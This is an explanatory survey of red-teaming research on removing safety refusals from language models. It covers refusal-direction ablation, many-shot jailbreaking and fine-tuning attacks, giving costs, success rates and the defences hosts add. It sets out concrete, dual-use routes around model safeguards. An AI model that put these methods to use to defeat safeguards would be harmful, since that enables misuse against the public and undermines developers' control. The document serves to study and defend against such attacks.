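The full edit reduced refusals by 41 to 89 percentage points on seven sets of harmful requests. Erasing a random direction at right angles to the refusal direction had no effect, so general damage alone doesn't explain the result. Shi and colleagues work at a company, Continuum AI, and present the edit partly as groundwork for security tools that don't refuse, so they had a reason to want it to succeed. However, they also report where it failed.

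Smaller mixture-of-experts models are vulnerable to related attacks. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) shifted the activations of gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE along a refusal direction instead of erasing that direction. Attack success rates ranged from 65% to 95% across the three models and three system-prompt settings. A direction taken from a single expert's output recovered 78% of the effect on average, though it did worse when the system prompt contained safety instructions.

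One of those models, gpt-oss-20b, is also a reasoning model, so it writes out its thinking before it answers. Ablation applies to every token, including the tokens of that thinking, where the model has more opportunities to notice that a request is harmful. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* used the technique on gpt-oss-20b by editing each expert separately with the same direction.

Whether ablation is getting harder over time is less clear. The developer of one popular ablation program says that older models are easy to edit but that erasing a direction often fails on the latest ones. The developer's alternative adjusts the weights, without looking for a direction, until the internal outputs for harmful requests resemble those for harmless requests. It also tries to keep the outputs for harmless requests the same.

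Young tested the claim on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release from the same family. The newer models included Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. Each edit had the same limited search budget and the same cap on one measure of how much it changed the model. An automatic judge then counted how many of 972 harmful requests the edited models still refused.

After the direction-based edits, the newer models retained between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more refusal than their predecessors. After the alternative method, the difference ranged from 26 points less to 34 points more. Only one difference, for the OLMo models after direction-based edits, clearly exceeded the variation Young would expect between repeated runs. The apparent improvement in the Gemma pair came from a set of malicious-code requests, and on the public test sets the newer model retained less refusal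 than the older one.

These results don't support a general claim that newer models resist ablation, or that they don't. Young ran the alternative method only once per model, and nobody has checked the judge against human ratings of edited models. The limited budget is an even bigger caveat. An attacker with a frozen copy can keep searching for a better edit for years, so a high refusal rate in this test says little about what the attacker will eventually achieve. (Some researchers have trained models specifically to resist ablation, which a later section covers.)

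### What the edited model can still do

Removing refusals is more worrying because it seems to leave the model about as capable as before. Arditi and colleagues tested models before and after the edit on MMLU (general knowledge), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (school maths). For the largest model in each family, no score changed by more than 1.5 percentage points. Llama 2 70B's maths score rose from 53.0% to 54.5%, but that is probably noise.

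The same five models all scored lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, with drops of 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues note that the test includes questions on conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, where a safety-trained model is already close to refusing. Removing refusals might well change those answers without making the model worse at anything else.

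Later measurements also mostly show little loss of capability. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports MMLU scores for six models with 8 to 32 billion weights, on a sample of 1,000 questions. Ablating the refusal direction changed five of the scores by less than one point. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 74.7% to 72.6%, while ablating a random direction gave a score of 74.8%. Shi and colleagues detected no loss of capability in GLM-5.3-Flash.

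A badly made edit can still harm a model's performance on other tasks. In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025), one program cut Yi-1.5-9B's GSM8K score by almost 19 points, to about 52%, while another raised it slightly, to 72%. The loss therefore came from how the first program made the edit, and an attacker could avoid it by trying both programs and keeping the better result.

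Removing the refusal direction doesn't necessarily make a model more skilled at harmful tasks. Young cites an experiment in which erasing a single direction raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. Ablation gives an attacker the abilities that the model already has. Llama 2's abilities are limited by 2026 standards, so the same edit matters much more on a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in software.

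### How edited models spread

Most people who use an edited model can download one from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, instead of making it themselves. Several counts of these models exist, but they use different definitions, and they all combine ablated models with models whose safeguards were removed by fine-tuning or other methods.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. New uploads rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. The uncensored models averaged 15,461 downloads, but a typical one probably had far fewer, because a few very popular models raised the average. The tenth most downloaded had more than 2.5 million. Hugging Face had put a content warning on only about 17% of the uncensored models.

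*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 12,360 repositories, or project pages, connected with removing safeguards. Of these, 3,471 held original uncensored models and 8,164 held compressed copies of models. Compression lets a model run on cheaper hardware, so more people can use the edited models. The paper also found 1,643 software projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that used or recommended an uncensored model. The totals are approximate because a language model sorted the pages on Hugging Face.

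Hugging Face occasionally removes edited models. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in early October 2026 the site took down an edited version of GLM-5.3 whose creator had advertised it for offensive hacking. The same creator still had other edited models on the site in November, including another version of GLM-5.3. The site's rules prohibit models designed for attacks on computer systems, but the removal of refusals doesn't prove that a model was designed for that. Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about edited models.

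### The sale of an edited GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is an example of how fast this can happen with a powerful model. Its Chinese developer, Z.ai, announced it on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the company said the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned, and that it wanted to strengthen the safeguards first. Z.ai published the weights on August 28.

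Three days later, on August 31, a Palo Alto startup called Abliteration launched a version with many of the safeguards removed. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, reports that the company used the weight edit described above. The company advertised the result for "offensive cyber" work and for testing other AI systems, and claimed that the original model's abilities were unchanged. A spokesperson said that its models still would not produce text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm.

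The company sells access to the edited model through an API and doesn't offer the weights for download, according to famesystems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026). This makes the model easier for customers to use, because the company supplies the hardware as well as the model. According to KIberblick, running GLM-5.3 requires at least 217 GB, far more than an ordinary computer can handle.

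In late September, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that, in their own tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Stokel-Walker adds that the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests after the researchers removed its safety restrictions, and that it wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an obvious interest in making open-weight rivals look dangerous, but its results fit with what Shi and colleagues found on GLM-5.3-Flash.

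If Z.ai strengthened the model during those two weeks, it wasn't enough to stop a small company from using a technique that had been public for more than two years. Any tester could have tried it on the weights before August 28. It isn't clear whether Z.ai tried it and published the weights anyway.

The company Abliteration released a cheaper model on October 23, this time an edited version of a DeepSeek model. Wright notes in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘* (2026) that the launch came in the same week that researchers disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly seven in ten websites. The company said the model was for product owners and people who defend computer systems. TechCrunch had reported in September that the company's AI agreed to write code for stealing saved passwords and to help cultivate a dangerous pathogen.

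## How does many-shot prompting work?

Unlike ablation, which edits the model itself, many-shot prompting changes only the text that the model reads. It exploits an ability that developers want their models to have, called in-context learning, which lets a model pick up a task from examples in the prompt. For example, if a prompt lists English words with their French translations and then gives one more English word, the model will probably supply the French.

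An attacker writes a prompt containing an invented conversation in which a user makes one forbidden request after another and an assistant answers them all. Researchers call each request and its answer a shot. The attacker's real request comes last, and the model tends to continue the pattern by answering it.

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) tried this with hundreds of examples. Others had described it with a handful in 2023, when most models could not read much more. During that year, the longest context windows (the maximum number of tokens a model can read at once) grew from about the length of an essay to that of several novels. Many-shot prompting is therefore an improvement on a known attack, at least against models released after those first experiments, and longer windows made it much stronger.

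### From five examples to 256

Anil and colleagues wrote their examples with a model that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. On Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, the attack failed completely with five examples and worked consistently with 256, getting the model to insult users and produce violent and deceitful content. The rate of harmful answers to malicious requests had not levelled off even with the longest prompts, which were nearly 70,000 tokens.

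The researchers compared several developers' models on an easier task, yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy. About 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B all adopt the harmful behaviour. The weakness was therefore not specific to one company's training, though answering "yes" to a question about psychopathy is much less serious than explaining how to make a weapon.

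The examples don't have to cover the subject of the attacker's final request. When that request involved deception, examples about discrimination alone didn't work, but a mixture from every category except deception worked as well as the standard attack. This makes the attack more useful to attackers, who may not have any examples of the kind of answer they want.

### The power law

Anil and colleagues found that the effect of adding examples followed a simple formula, a power law:

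$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful response} \mid n \text{ examples})] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful response after reading $n$ examples, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many requests. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so the minus sign makes the left side positive. A lower value means that the harmful response is more likely. $C$ sets the height of the curve, $\alpha$ sets how fast it falls as the attacker adds examples, and $K$ is the floor that it approaches in a very long prompt. (Because the formula describes probabilities, researchers can see an attack getting stronger before it has ever succeeded. A later section discusses whether such curves can serve as forecasts.)

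Suppose $C = 5$, $\alpha = 0.3$ and $K = 0$ (invented numbers). With one example, the value is 5, which corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%. With 256 examples, the value falls to $5 \times 256^{-0.3}$, or about 0.95, and the typical probability rises to about 39%.

Now suppose that further safety training raises $C$ to 6 but leaves $\alpha$ alone. To get back to 0.95, the attacker needs

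$$n = 256 \times \left(\frac{6}{5}\right)^{1/0.3} \approx 470$$

examples, which is less than twice as many. If the training had halved $\alpha$ to 0.15 instead, the attacker would have needed $256^2$, or 65,536.

| Examples in the prompt | Original model ($C = 5$, $\alpha = 0.3$) | Higher curve ($C = 6$, $\alpha = 0.3$) | Flatter curve ($C = 5$, $\alpha = 0.15$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 6.00 | 5.00 |
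| 5 | 3.09 | 3.70 | 3.93 |
| 256 | 0.95 | 1.14 | 2.18 |
| 470 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 1.99 |

Anil and colleagues tested supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on good answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises the model's answers. Both raised the curve, making a harmful response less likely when the prompt contained no examples, but neither reduced $\alpha$, so the curve did not flatten.

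Anil and colleagues then trained models specifically on many-shot attacks with up to ten examples. The attacker again needed a longer prompt, but a long enough one would still work. They acknowledge that this training may be enough for a model with a limited context window. But they also found that adding a second jailbreak to the prompt could make the attack work with fewer examples, which would cancel some of the training's benefit.

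Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had a larger $\alpha$, so they learned faster from harmful examples. They also learned faster from examples of many harmless tasks. This is a problem for developers, because a model that couldn't learn from examples would be safer but much less useful.

### Why training left the slope alone

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, offer an explanation based on Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. They treat the model as if it were guessing which task it faces. In a simplified version with two possible tasks, complying and refusing, the odds after $n$ examples are

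$$\frac{P(\text{comply})}{P(\text{refuse})} = \frac{\rho_c}{\rho_r} \times r^n$$

The starting odds are $\rho_c / \rho_r$, and $r$ is how many times more likely each example is if the task is to comply.

Suppose the starting odds are 1 to 1,000 and $r$ is 1.1. The odds become even after about 73 examples. If safety training lowers the starting odds a thousandfold, to 1 to 1,000,000, the attacker needs about 145 examples. Safety training that changes only the starting odds therefore protects much less than it appears to in a test without examples.

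Arora and colleagues found this pattern when they compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta trained it to follow instructions. The training lowered the starting probability of unsafe behaviour, but many-shot prompting still worked. This doesn't prove models reason this way. The Bayesian formula, the power law and two other curves fitted the results from real models about equally well, so the power law is best treated as a good description of the data rather than an established mechanism.

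Another possible explanation is that the examples shift the model's activations. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put the same harmful request after 1 to 16 harmful examples and recorded the activations at the request's last token. In both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the activations started in the region typical of harmful requests and moved steadily as examples were added, reaching the region typical of harmless requests by 16 examples. Many-shot prompting may therefore work similarly to ablation, except that its effect lasts only while the examples are in the prompt.

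Chen and colleagues also argue that putting the examples in the prompt has nearly the same effect as fine-tuning the model on them. Their derivation is an approximation that holds only if each example has a small effect, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Does a short window protect an older model?

Llama 2 can read only 4,096 tokens at a time, so a prompt with 128 examples leaves 32 tokens for each, enough for a yes-or-no question but not for detailed instructions. If the 70,000-token prompts for Claude 2.0 were the ones with 256 examples, each example took about 270 tokens, and only 15 of that length would fit in Llama 2's window. Nguyen and colleagues tried twenty examples on Llama 2 7B without success, and that number was probably close to the limit.

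The short context window turned out to be weak protection, because better examples could make up for the lack of space. In June 2024, Zheng, Pang and colleagues got the same model to comply with more than 80% of harmful requests using only a few examples (*Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses*). They inserted the model's own formatting markers into the prompt and used random search to choose the examples.

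Other long-prompt attacks can also work with shorter prompts. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) describes one that doesn't rely on many-shot examples and originally needed 9,569 tokens. A 4,233-token version, slightly too long for Llama 2's context window, still succeeded on at least 96% of 50 requests to Qwen2.5 7B.

The window isn't fixed, either. Llama 2 keeps track of word order by rotating parts of its activations through an angle that depends on each token's position. One way to extend the window is to compress the positions. If $L$ is the old length and $L'$ the new one, the scale factor is

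$$s = \frac{L'}{L}$$

With $s = 4$, token 16,384 gets position 4,096's original angle, so all the angles stay within the model's usual range. *YaRN* (2023), which appeared two months after Llama 2, covers several such methods, some of which need no further training. It reports that with one of these, Llama 2 13B kept getting better at predicting text as the input grew to 16,000 tokens. An input of that length could hold about 60 examples of 270 tokens each.

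Anyone with a copy of Llama 2 can extend its context window beyond the length Meta tested. Whether this makes the model more vulnerable to many-shot prompting is unknown. No published experiment appears to have run the attack on the same older open-weight model before and after an extension.

Indirect evidence suggests that many-shot prompting would probably work on a Llama 2 model with an extended context window. *LongSafety* (2024), a set of training data, included experiments that combined safety training on short prompts with ordinary training on long ones. The resulting models were not reliably safe on long prompts. Llama 2's safety training could only have used short prompts, so there is little reason to expect its refusals to hold up across a window four times as long. However, an extended model may be worse at learning from distant examples, which would weaken the attack. A fair test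 would also have to check how often the extended model answers harmful requests without any examples, because the extension itself might have damaged the refusals.

Anil and colleagues describe a similar problem with hosted models, where a longer context window seemed harmless but made a new attack possible. A developer that hosts its own model can test the longer window before offering it, whereas Meta could not control when or how people would extend Llama 2's window.

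### Training that travels with the weights

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta prepared its next generation of models for the attack by fine-tuning them on examples of safe behaviour after a series of unsafe answers. Meta says this effectively neutralised attacks with up to 256 examples and had little effect on helpfulness. Unlike a filter, this protection comes with every downloaded copy. But Meta's safety benchmarks were internal, so outsiders can't reproduce the result.

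Later tests on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B were less encouraging. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) gave the model 48 examples of an assistant answering harmful questions, and two judge models rated only about 55% of its next answers appropriate. After they fine-tuned it on roughly 4,000 conversations, including many-shot attacks that ended in a proper refusal, that share rose to 98%.

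More importantly, the training flattened the curve, and on some sets of requests it removed the slope. This contradicts Anil and colleagues, whose paper Panickssery also worked on. Ackerman and Panickssery think the difference came from their training data, which also included attacks that used imitation speaker labels instead of real ones.

Their result is promising, but they tested only up to 48 examples. They estimated that on one set of requests the improved model would start to fail at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They gave the model's context window as 8,192 tokens, so they considered this about four times more than it could read. But Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, ran Llama 3.1 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. If the estimate is right, an attacker could reach the point of failure without extending the context window.

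Kim and colleagues also found that the examples don't need to be harmful. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models on 50 clearly harmful requests after filling the prompt with various kinds of text. Prompt length mattered more than the number of examples. Harmless questions and answers worked at least as well as harmful ones on the Llama models, and meaningless filler text sometimes worked better.

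Success typically peaked at 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell, and rose again near the end of the window, rather than rising steadily as the power law might suggest. These experiments measured how often attacks succeeded, not the probability of a given response, so the two sets of results don't directly conflict. Most of the experiments began with an instruction to play a malicious role. With a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt was close to its maximum length. Long filler text alone is therefore not a complete attack, or at least not a reliable one.

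Kim and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta's instruction and safety training. The trained version resisted harmful examples better, but it was more vulnerable than the untrained one when the examples were harmless. They don't establish why. Meta may have trained the model to recognise the published attack, and that training may not have carried over to a variant with harmless examples.

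Other researchers have also found that long, harmless text can make models less safe. *LongSafety* (2025), a benchmark that shares its name with the training data above, found that Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the accompanying text grew longer. GPT-4o became much less safe with the first 500 words but hardly changed after that. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) builds an attack from long educational passages that cover the subject of the request but don't contain the answer.

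The original attack works much less well on some models. Chen and colleagues report that, with 256 harmful examples, it succeeded 10.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model. On Llama 3.1 8B, its success rate peaked at 63.5%. This conflicts with the earlier worry that larger models would be easier to attack this way, although their developers had also had more time to prepare.

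### What a host can add

A company that hosts a model can change the user's prompt before the model reads it. Anil and colleagues tested two such changes on Claude 2.0, using attacks with 205 examples and requests involving deception. Putting examples of refusals at the start of the prompt reduced the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%, while putting warnings before and after the user's text reduced it to 2%. They didn't test whether the warnings made the model worse at ordinary tasks.

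Chen and colleagues added a single example of a refused request to prompts for Llama 3.1 8B. Placing it at the start of the prompt reduced the attack's success rate from 63.5% to 58.0%, while placing it after the user's request reduced the rate to 4.2%. Two defences that retrained the model left the rate at 25% and 28%. (The paper gives the 63.5% figure for 32 examples in one place and 64 in another, so the comparison may not be exact.) The added refusal barely affected responses to harmless requests, whereas one of the retrained models wrongly refused 28% of them on one test, up from 9%.

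Hosts can also strip from user input the markers that separate speakers. When Ackerman and Panickssery forced the attacker to use imitation labels instead, Llama 3.1 8B gave appropriate answers to at least 99% of harmful requests without any retraining. It still insulted users in more than half of the tests designed to provoke insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that the model was too weak to understand the imitation labels, in which case stripping the markers would protect a more capable model less.

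These measures also work when a company hosts an open-weight model for its customers. Many-shot prompting is most useful to an attacker in that setting, because a customer can write a long prompt but usually can't edit the weights. Someone with their own copy can leave out the warnings and keep the real markers. But they would have little reason to use hundreds of examples, because removing the refusal direction once makes the model answer short requests.

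## How have fine-tuning attacks developed?

Fine-tuning trains a model on examples of compliance instead of putting them in the prompt, as many-shot prompting does, so the effect stays in the weights after the conversation ends. Attackers may fine-tune a model to remove its refusals and so get at abilities it already has, or to make it better at something, such as writing exploits. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) argue in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that attackers' fine-tuning often only removes refusals. Pretraining, the long initial training on huge amounts of text, has already taught the model a lot about harmful subjects.

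### The first attacks on Llama 2

Fine-tuning uses the same kind of calculation as any other training. Given requests $x_i$ and the answers $a_i$ that the trainer wants, the computer looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights $\theta$ that makes this quantity small:

$$-\sum_i \log P(a_i \mid x_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

A developer who wants a safer model can use refusals as the answers to harmful requests. An attacker uses harmful answers instead.

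Four teams published fine-tuning attacks on Llama 2 in October and November 2023, within about four months of its release. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, needed the fewest examples. They tested the 7B chat model on 330 harmful requests and measured the share of answers that GPT-4 gave the worst possible rating. Training on ten harmful examples, which changed the weights only five times, raised that share from 0.3% to 50%. Training on 100 raised it to 80%. The ten-example attack worked even better on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that OpenAI allowed customers to fine-tune, where it cost less than $0.20 and raised the share from 1.8% to 88.8%.

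In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight chat models from five organisations with 100 examples and about one GPU-hour (one graphics processor running for an hour). They left illegal activity, hate speech and malware out of the training examples, then tested the models on 200 questions about those subjects. Llama 2 13B answered none of them before fine-tuning and 99.5% afterwards. All the training examples were in English, but the model also answered 98.5% of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French. Its average score on six tests of general ability fell only from 55.8 to 55.1.

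This spread to new subjects and languages suggests that the attack removes a general tendency to refuse, so an attacker doesn't need examples of the particular thing they want.

Training every weight in a larger model takes a lot of memory. The other two teams avoided this by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. For a table of weights $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the corrected table is

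$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. If $d$ and $k$ are both 1,000 and $r$ is 10, the attacker trains 20,000 numbers instead of a million.

*BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) used this method to undo the safety training of the 13B model for less than $200. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) did the same to the largest model on a single GPU, also for less than $200, including the cost of generating the examples. The original 70B model refused 95% of 783 harmful requests, while the fine-tuned one refused 0.6%. The 70B model's score on the general knowledge test MMLU went from 62% before fine-tuning to 63% after.

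Meta could have run all of these attacks before the release. LoRA dates from 2021 and its memory-saving version from May 2023, and Meta suggested in its guide to Llama 2 that users fine-tune the model for their own products. In 2022, Henderson and colleagues had already proposed models that would resist fine-tuning for harmful purposes. But as Lermen and colleagues point out, Meta's release paper describes its safety testing in detail without discussing this threat. Fine-tuning was therefore an untried mechanism, though Meta had good reason to try it. In October 2023, Lermen and colleagues urged developers to evaluate fine-tuning before publishing weights, so anyone who has released a model since then had been warned of the risk.

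### Losing safety by accident

Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when nobody intends it to. They trained the 7B chat model for one pass through Alpaca, a widely used set of harmless instructions and answers, following Meta's recommended procedure. The rate of harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. With Dolly, a similar set, it rose from 0.6% to 12.1%. They suggest that the model may forget some of its safety training while learning something else, or that training it to be more helpful may conflict with training it to refuse.

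An attacker can make a model answer harmful requests by fine-tuning it on examples that contain nothing harmful. Qi and colleagues wrote ten such examples, which taught the model to think of itself as a completely obedient assistant. After fine-tuning, the rate of harmful answers reached 72.1%. None of the automatic content filters they tried flagged the examples. Evading filters matters most for attacks on hosted models, because their developers can inspect the training data.

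Accidental weakening of refusals matters for open-weight models because so many people adapt them. A business that fine-tunes a model to answer customers' questions may, without knowing it, make its refusals weaker than the developer measured. Microsoft (2026) advises companies to rerun safety tests whenever they adapt a model, alongside the usual tests of ability.

### Cheaper attacks and better answers

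By July 2024, the computing cost of the attack had fallen to less than $2.50, the amount Volkov (2024) needed in *Badllama 3* to fine-tune Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes on one GPU. On requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs, the attack success rate rose from 7% to 96%. Fine-tuning the 8B model took five minutes, or half an hour on a free online service. Because LoRA stores its changes separately from the model, the attacker can share a file of less than 100 MB that removes the refusals from anyone else's copy. Others can therefore reuse the attacker's work, as with the suffix attacks on Llama 2.

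Those prices exclude the cost of creating the training data. Volkov reused examples from two of the 2023 attacks, about 18,000 rough question-and-answer pairs from one and about 5,000 better ones from the other. Lermen and colleagues' $200 budget had to cover writing the examples, so it is not directly comparable with the later $2.50 figure.

Volkov also describes a longer trend, with the attack taking hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The 2022 figure is an estimate for a 65B model, scaled up from the time it took to teach a 7B model to follow instructions, in a project that didn't remove any safety training. Part of the drop also came from smaller models. Llama 3 8B does about as well on general knowledge as the original Llama 65B, so there is much less to train. The attack clearly takes less compute than it used to, but better attack methods account for less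 of the drop than these figures suggest.

More recent work has improved the answers that attackers get. Jailbreak prompts often make a model's answers vaguer or less accurate, so a criminal may get past the refusal and still learn little. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) introduced jailbreak-tuning, in which the attacker adds a jailbreak to each harmful training example and then uses the same jailbreak in later requests. This training makes the model unusually susceptible to that jailbreak.

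Murphy and colleagues scored answers from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning brought GPT-4o to about 0.35. Adding a harmless style instruction to the same examples at least doubled that score. Jailbreaks that press the model to put helpfulness first scored highest, coming close to the maximum on the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic let customers fine-tune. The average job cost about $50.

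Two of the companies screened training data, so the researchers had to hide their harmful examples among many harmless ones. Someone with an open-weight model can train on harmful examples alone, which makes the attack more effective. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had no such screening, doing this raised the harmfulness score by about 50 points out of 100 compared with training on the mixture. Training runs took 15 minutes on average for the two open-weight models in the study, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. In some runs, as few as ten harmful examples were enough to remove nearly all refusals.

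Murphy and colleagues found that jailbreaks that worked better as plain prompts also tended to work better in fine-tuning. They caution that they had few data points. If the pattern holds, a tester or an attacker could save compute by trying many jailbreaks as prompts and fine-tuning with only the best ones.

### One request and no answers

All these attacks need examples of the answers the attacker wants. *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. The Microsoft researchers gave each model one request, for a fake news article that could cause panic, and no example answer. The model wrote several answers, and GPT-4.1 scored them. Answers scored higher for doing what the request asked, and for being more harmful and more detailed.

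The training method is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It compares each answer with the others in its group. If answer $i$ gets the score $s_i$, and the group has the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{s_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose four answers score 0, 0, 1 and 3. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.22, so the advantages are about −0.82, −0.82, 0 and 1.63. Training makes the last answer more probable, and the model then writes a new group of answers. A second term in the calculation penalises the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, which helps preserve its other abilities.

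The attack depends on the model sometimes complying slightly more than usual. If every answer were an identical refusal, all the scores would be the same and the training would have no differences to learn from. Repeated sampling exploits the same variation, as it did on Llama 2.

Russinovich and colleagues tried the attack on 15 open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion weights. On gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on Sorry-Bench, a benchmark with 44 categories of request, rose from 13% to 93%. Some of those categories, such as medical and financial advice, aren't very dangerous. The rate rose from 0% to 46% on a benchmark that gives more credit for useful detail and is probably a better guide to what a criminal would gain.

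Across all 15 models, the single-request attack averaged 79% on a score that multiplies an attack's success rate by the share of ordinary ability the model kept. Models that other people had already ablated averaged 69%, though a more careful edit might have scored higher. For gpt-oss-20b, ablation did slightly better on three of the five harmful-request benchmarks.

This attack improves on earlier ones by needing less data, though it takes more computing than ablation and requires a second model to act as judge. Its ingredients weren't new. GRPO appeared in February 2024, before any of the 15 models were released, and Meta had used reinforcement learning to make Llama 2 safer in 2023. Reversing the reward is a fairly obvious thing to try. A tester might not have guessed that one mild request would be enough, but the attack is an improved use of a known mechanism.

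| Date | Attack | Data | Computing or cost | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Qi and colleagues | 10 harmful examples | Under $0.20 on GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B | Harmful answers: 1.8% to 88.8%, and 0.3% to 50% |
| October 2023 | Yang and colleagues | 100 harmful examples | About one GPU-hour | Llama 2 13B and seven others | Violations on Llama 2 13B: 0% to 99.5% |
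| October 2023 | Lermen and colleagues | About 5,000 pairs | One GPU, under $200 with data | Llama 2 70B | Refusals: 95% to 0.6% |
| November 2023 | Gade and colleagues | About 18,000 pairs | Under $200 | Llama 2 13B | Safety training effectively undone |
| July 2024 | Volkov | Reused from 2023 | 45 minutes, under $2.50 | Llama 3 70B | Success on chemical and biological requests: 7% to 96% |
| July 2025 | Murphy and colleagues | 100 harmful examples, sometimes 10 | About $50 per hosted job; 15 minutes on open models | Hosted GPT, Gemini and Claude models; Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B | Near-maximum harmfulness on the hosted models |
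| February 2026 | Russinovich and colleagues | One request, no answers | Reinforcement learning with a judge model | gpt-oss-20b and 14 others | Success on gpt-oss-20b: 13% to 93% |

The results in the last column come from different requests and judges, so they don't show which attack is strongest. The data column is easier to compare and shows that attackers no longer need a collection of harmful answers.

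### Why so little training is enough

Yang and colleagues report that Meta used about 100,000 examples to make Llama 2 safe. Attackers undid this safety training by fine-tuning the model on ten examples. The best-known explanation is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) made this case in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared the probabilities that a model gave to each token of harmful answers before and after safety training. The probabilities differed a lot at the start of the answer and much less after that. They also forced a version of Llama 2 7B without safety training to begin its answers with a short refusal. It usually carried on refusing, and with some openings, its rate of harmful answers fell from more than two-thirds to a few percent. A model with no safety training can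 therefore look quite safe if it is made to start its answers with a refusal.

This helps explain why fine-tuning works so quickly. The quantity that training reduces is a sum over the tokens of the answer:

$$-\log P(a \mid x) = -\sum_t \log P(a_t \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

Suppose a safety-trained model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0.001 and every later token a probability of 0.5 (invented numbers). In the sum of negative log probabilities, the first token contributes about 6.9 and each later one about 0.7, so the first contributes as much as the next ten combined. A few updates that make the first token more likely therefore remove much of the total. After that token, the model continues much as it would have before it learned to refuse.

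In a more direct test from the same paper, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on harmful examples but limited how far the probabilities of the first few tokens could move. The limit reduced the attack success rate from about 89% to about 5%, which is strong evidence that those first tokens matter for that model. The method is only useful to a company that runs the fine-tuning for its customers, because an attacker with the weights would leave the limit out.

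The explanation fits later models less well. If refusals depended only on the first tokens, writing those tokens for the model should work about as well as any other attack. Kuo and colleagues started Llama 3.1 8B's replies with a fixed, agreeable opening, and the success rate rose only from 13% to 20% on one set of requests and from 5% to 10% on another. Ablation reached 85% and 97% on the same sets, although with up to 96 tries per request. Struppek and colleagues had far more success with a variety of openings, so Kuo and colleagues may have chosen a poor one.

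Russinovich and colleagues also found changes beyond the opening. They asked Gemma 3 12B to rate the harmfulness of 100 requests from 0 to 9, before and after the single-request attack. The average rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96, and 93 of the 100 requests received a lower rating. The model had become more willing to answer and also treated the requests as less harmful.

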